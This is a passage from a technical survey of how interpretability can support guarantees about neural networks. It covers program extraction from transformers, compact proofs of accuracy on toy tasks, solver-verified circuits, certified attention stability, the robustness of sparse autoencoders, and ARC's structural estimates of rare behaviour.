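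The method first translates the whole transformer into a variant of RASP. The translation is exact as long as each step that rescales the activations at a position can be replaced with a fixed linear operation. The program's variables start from the text's symbols and their positions, so they have a meaning from the beginning. But the program contains a separate variable for each path through the network and can be enormous. One four-layer transformer became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

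The second stage shortens the program. It removes parts that have little effect on the output and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "find the same symbol earlier in the text". The 16-million-line program came from a transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string. It shrank to three lines that count each character and choose the one with the highest count. The 56-line program from a one-layer transformer for the same task shrank to an equivalent program.

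Another transformer learned which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets, up to four levels deep. Its program counts opening and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are still open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. For example, after two opening brackets and one closing bracket, either kind may follow, but the string may not end.

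Huang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the program gave the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of test inputs. They trained on strings of up to about 50 symbols and checked which models still worked on strings of up to 150:

| Tasks | Model worked on longer strings | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 tasks | 8 |
| Algorithmic | 3 tasks did not | 0 |
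| Formal languages | 14 tasks | 9 |
| Formal languages | 3 tasks did not | 0 |

They suspect that models which fail on longer strings rely on tangled shortcuts, so there is no short program to recover. This does not explain the five failures among formal languages whose models did work on longer strings, and a short program may exist for some of those. For nested brackets, the method succeeded at depths of two, four and twelve but failed at three because it could not replace the rescaling steps with linear ones.

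The method applies to small transformers similar to GPT-2 that each learned a single formal task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, though one might describe how such a model performs a particular task.

The first stage resembles a compiler pass with a correctness proof, because the weights fully determine the translation. The second resembles an optimization that has passed only random tests. At the 90% threshold, the short program may still disagree with the network on up to one input in ten.

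## Proofs about networks that rest on such a match

A network that only roughly follows a readable algorithm does not refine it, but the algorithm can still help prove something about the network. To do this, one bounds how far the network can depart from the algorithm and checks whether that is enough to change the answer. The resulting theorem applies to the real network even if the algorithm is a slightly wrong explanation of it.

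Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). One can always prove a network's accuracy on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them and counting the right answers. Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible.

### The largest of four numbers

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

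The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head divides its attention among the four numbers, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. The head copies each number to the output in proportion to the attention it received. For the input 12, 7, 40, 39, the number 40 gets about 77% of the attention, 39 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none. The network therefore gives 40 the highest score. A separate path carries the last number straight to the output but has little effect.

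Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a lower bound on the accuracy from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. The program thus plays the part of a validator that somebody has proved correct. It has to run again for each network, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They tried 102 proof strategies, including these three:

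| Proof | What it uses | Average accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Also which quantities hardly affect each path | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |

The cubic proof is named for the number of operations it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It relies on attention producing a weighted average, which means that a mixture of two smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone. Checking simpler inputs such as 12, 12, 40, 39 and 7, 7, 40, 39, which contain at most three different values, is therefore enough to cover the input 12, 7, 40, 39. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof assumes the worst order instead of trying them all. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute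 force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

The sub-cubic proof cannot afford to look at every combination of three values, so it has to treat parts of the calculation separately even when they depend on the same value. Suppose the right answer's lead is f + g, and both terms depend on y:

| y | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | between 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0 | between 10 and 11 |

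The lead is never below 10. But a proof that minimizes f and g separately shows only that the lead is at least 0, because f's minimum of 0 is in the second row and g's minimum of 0 is in the first. A better proof first adds each row's average of g to f, which gives 10.5 in both rows. The rest of g is never below −0.5, so the lead is at least 10. This trick works when g depends mostly on y, and the explanation of the network shows where it does. Without the trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%.

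The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with one simple pattern. With the same amount of computation, these proofs gave better bounds for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern.

### Why unexplained errors count in full

The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables of weights. The product follows the simple pattern closely, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next one. Gross and colleagues tried to save more work by simplifying each of the four tables before multiplying them. Each simplification left a small remainder that looked like noise. But the bound on the combined effect of these remainders was orders of magnitude larger than their actual effect, so the accuracy guarantee became worthless.

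As with compressed networks, a proof must assume that errors add up in the worst way unless it can show otherwise. Suppose a network's score contains 100 errors of up to 0.01 each. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, their total is typically no more than about 0.1. When the right answer leads by 0.5, the network is almost certainly right, but a proof that uses only the maximum size of each error must allow for a total of 1, so it fails.

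Calculating what the errors really add up to would mean doing the work the explanation was supposed to save. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short, readable reason why the errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to produce short proofs about those networks.

### Later compact proofs

The networks in that study had no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that have one, trained on addition where sums wrap around at 59, so 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into and comes out of the MLP, but they confirmed it only by trying all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers.

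Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes the area of a rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, its value is:

(2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so within 0.03 of the point where a neuron measures it, the curve differs from the measured value by at most 0.06. Adding up such limits bounds the error for every input at once, in time that depends on the number of neurons instead of the number of inputs.

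In the main network, the bounds ranged from 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The bounds are loose because they don't account for cancellation between rectangles that are too high and others that are too low. They support this account of the MLP, but they don't prove that the whole network adds correctly.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did prove accuracy. Their networks take two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and have to name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 14,400 possible pairs. The proof has four steps:

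1. From the real network and the explanation, build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run the ideal network once. Its symmetry means that the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair.
3. For each pair, calculate how much of this lead the real network could lose by departing from the ideal one.
4. Count the pairs for which some of the lead must remain. If the lead is 5 and the real network can lose at most 3 of it, the real network is right.

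This guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. The team examined these failures and found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation.

An earlier explanation of the same kind of network had passed intervention experiments, but it gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network where they knew this explanation was wrong, and the results still supported it. A good bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention, but a bad bound is weak evidence against it, because the bound may be looser than necessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism by its accuracy and simplicity.

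People had to work out each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe. A crosscoder is a network that describes the activations in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. The proof bounds the error layer by layer, as proofs about compressed networks do. Part of the error each layer adds comes from neurons that several features act on, because the proof accounts only for the strongest feature.

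In a language model with 33 million weights, the strongest feature supplied 30% of a neuron's feature input on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid overlaps raised this to 80% but made its reconstruction of the activations about 20% worse. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. AI agents that write long proofs about compilers could probably do much of the manual work, but they would face the same problem with errors that have no known structure.

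### Circuits that a solver can check

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proves exact claims about circuits on a declared list of inputs. The main task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The claims concern only the choice between these two marks and ignore the rest of the model's vocabulary. There are four of them:

- **Equivalence:** on every listed input, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
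- **Invariance:** the choice doesn't depend on details that should not matter, such as the content of the quotation.
- **Necessity:** for each connection in the circuit, there is an input for which deleting the connection changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** no small change to the final activations alters the choice.

Testing cannot establish robustness, because robustness covers infinitely many changes, but a simple formula can. Suppose the right mark's score exceeds the other mark's by m, and each final activation may change by up to ε. Let s be the sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' weights on these activations. The lead can fall by at most ε · s, so the network still chooses the right mark if m > ε · s. With m = 0.5 and s = 20, this holds for every ε below 0.025.

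One of Somani's three ways of connecting networks to programs is direct verification, which gives the solver the circuit itself. This worked for a model with about 8,000 weights and 128 possible inputs per task, but in larger models attention multiplies too many unknowns together for the solver to handle.

Surrogate verification trains a small, simple network to imitate the circuit, checks the imitation on every input in a bounded set, and then compares the program with the imitation. In one case, a program for quotation marks agreed with all the examples used to select it, but the solver found that it was wrong on the input `!"!`.

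The third way is to install the program in the network. Somani turned to this for a model the size of GPT-2 after failing to find a small circuit that was always right. A circuit with 17 connections chose the wrong quotation mark on one of 512 new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, a circuit got all 512 right, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

To make the model easier to verify, Somani removed the steps that rescale its activations. Somani then used a short program to replace the part of an attention head that determines which positions it attends to. Retraining the whole model restored the right answers, but the model no longer relied on the program. Somani therefore trained only the weights that carry the program's output and froze the rest. These weights have no effect when the program is switched off, so training them could not create a new way around it.

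The final circuit has three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP and the program to the output. Somani proved all four properties for 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Running the circuit on those prompts would be enough to establish equivalence, so the proof is most useful for robustness.

The theorem covers the circuit with the rest of the model switched off. In tests, the complete modified model also chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts, but this was not proved. The model has other ways to reach the answer. Before Somani installed the programs, removing the two relevant attention heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct. Somani doesn't claim that the original model follows the program. The solver also found that the circuit fails on an input outside the list. The method is closer to Tracr, which compiles programs into weights, than to checking what training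 produced.

### Guarantees for a region of inputs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds circuits automatically and proves that each one matches the full network throughout a region, such as an image and all slightly altered versions of it. The program starts with the full network and tries to delete one part at a time. A verifier runs the remaining circuit and the full network on the same unknown input. The program keeps the deletion only if the verifier proves that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other.

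They compared this with the usual method, which checks each deletion on sample inputs:

| Images | Circuits from sampling that match throughout the region | Average time, sampling | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

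All the circuits found with proofs match throughout the region, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. On MNIST, they have about 16 neurons, compared with 13.

Deleting one part at a time can still leave a circuit larger than necessary. For example, a circuit might calculate x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Deleting any one of the three terms gives a wrong answer, but deleting both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues proved that their search avoids this problem if adding parts to a matching circuit always leaves it matching, and they give conditions that ensure this.

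These circuits come from small image classifiers, because verifiers cannot yet handle much larger networks in this way. A circuit is still a network, though a smaller one, so somebody has to work out what it computes.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more modest claim about larger models, that an attention head keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. Its bounds use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so every weight must be at its lower limit, and the first is 0.2 larger than the second.

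They applied this to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had described as finding repeated names. In 60 sentences with a repeated name, they allowed each input number to change by up to 0.0005. Despite their shared description, the two heads differed greatly in stability. The guarantee held in all 60 sentences for one head but in only one sentence for the other. With the input unchanged, the second head attended most to the expected word in 36 of the 60 sentences.

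The guarantee covers only changes much smaller than replacing one word with another. Neither head passes at a change of 0.002, and even that is at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other word. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. Those results are therefore not strict proofs, though attacks on 450 cases found no counterexample.

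### Replacement networks

Researchers often study large language models through a replacement network, a more readable network trained to imitate one layer. It has many features, but only a few are active for any given text. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, while a transcoder reproduces what an MLP does to them. An auditor might block a request because a feature labeled "pathogen" is active, so it matters whether the feature stays active when a user rephrases the request.

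Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for rewordings that change the 20 most active features. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features in the top 20 both before and after rewording by the number in either top 20. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to 0.37, which means about 11 of the 20 features remained. Rewriting the sentence reduced it to 0.13, or about 5 remaining features. GPT-2's transcoder was more stable, at 0.79 and 0.54. In one example, the features for "culture" changed from a meaning related to pathogens to one related to workplaces.

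Part of the instability comes from the model itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-synonym substitutions. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between the model and its replacement. For a set of possible activations at one layer, they defined δ as the largest difference between any output of the replacement network and the corresponding value in the model. A verifier proves an upper limit on δ, and attacks give a lower limit by finding activations where the difference is large. In GPT-2, both limits tend to rise in later layers, so the replacement does get worse there.

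Training the replacement network to keep the verifier's limit low cut the proven limit by about 90% for the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, and the average number of active features fell to about 14. But Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they stay on the list when the input changes. A small gap shows that the replacement follows the model closely, so if the model reacts strongly to a synonym, a faithful replacement must too. A faithful replacement may also lack a feature for something dangerous.

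Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Following a set of inputs through the whole model produces bounds too wide to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff built a new set at each layer from the activations that sample rewordings produce, though other rewordings could produce activations outside that set. A proof about the whole model would have to show that everything one block can produce lies within the set assumed for the next, just as the squares of a simulation proof have to connect. Ladner and Althoff have not shown this yet, and the set for the layer 6 autoencoder is about five times too small.

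### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study by Gross and colleagues, wants to avoid worst-case assumptions. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers describes a plan to estimate a network's behavior from its structure, using assumptions that are plausible but unproven. For example, the estimate treats 100 small errors as independent if nothing suggests that they are related.

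Such an estimate also differs from sampling because it does not assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose we want the average score of the numbers below 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. We check 100 numbers and find that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. ARC's kind of estimate is 20/2³⁰, or almost 0, because it assumes that the scores of the unchecked numbers balance out.

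*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to MLPs with random weights. Its method calculates how the activations are distributed after each layer, without running any inputs through the network. For example, if a neuron's input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method also tracks how activations vary together and, for greater accuracy, how far they depart from a normal distribution.

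For networks with n units per layer, they proved that their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small average error. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks that had 256 units per layer, the method's squared error was sometimes more than 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. This could be useful for safety, because a failure that occurs once in a billion runs will probably never appear in a test.

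The theorem concerns the average error over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about a particular network. Trained weights are also far from random. ARC hopes to record structure as training adds it and pass this information to the estimator. According to its researcher, ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example of this step. The plan also needs a way to describe real inputs and a definition of the desired behavior.

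If the explanation behind a compact proof is wrong, the guarantee gets weaker but remains true, whereas a wrong assumption behind an estimate can make a dangerous network look safe. ARC argues that whenever an estimate fails there is a structural reason, and that taking this reason into account would correct the estimate, but somebody has to find the reason first.

### The results compared

The two studies that guarantee a network's accuracy cover so few inputs that a computer can run the network on all of them. The researchers know from doing this how close their bounds are to the true accuracy.

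| Work | Model | Domain | Kind of guarantee | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformers that pick the largest number | All 16,777,216 inputs | Minimum accuracy | The rest of the actual accuracy |
| Yip and colleagues | One-layer transformers that add on a 59-hour clock | All 3,481 inputs | Maximum error of the explanation of the MLP | That the whole network adds correctly |
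| Wu, Jaburi and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer that combine rearrangements | All 14,400 inputs | Minimum accuracy | Any accuracy for about half the networks |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Language model with 33 million weights | A chosen data set | Maximum error within one MLP layer | A useful bound for the whole model |
| Somani | Modified model the size of GPT-2 | 1,280 prompts | Exact choice between two marks by a three-connection circuit | Other prompts, the complete model and the original model |
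| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Regions around chosen images | Circuit stays within a set tolerance of the network | What the circuit computes |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny and GPT-2 | Tiny changes to the input numbers | Attention head keeps the same main target | Changes of wording, and strict bounds in deeper layers |
| Ladner and Althoff | Mainly GPT-2 and its replacement networks | A separate set of activations for each layer | Maximum gap between the model and its replacement | That every rewording stays within the sets |
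| Wu, Lecomte and colleagues | MLPs with random weights | Random inputs from a bell curve | Small average error of an estimate | Accuracy for any particular network |
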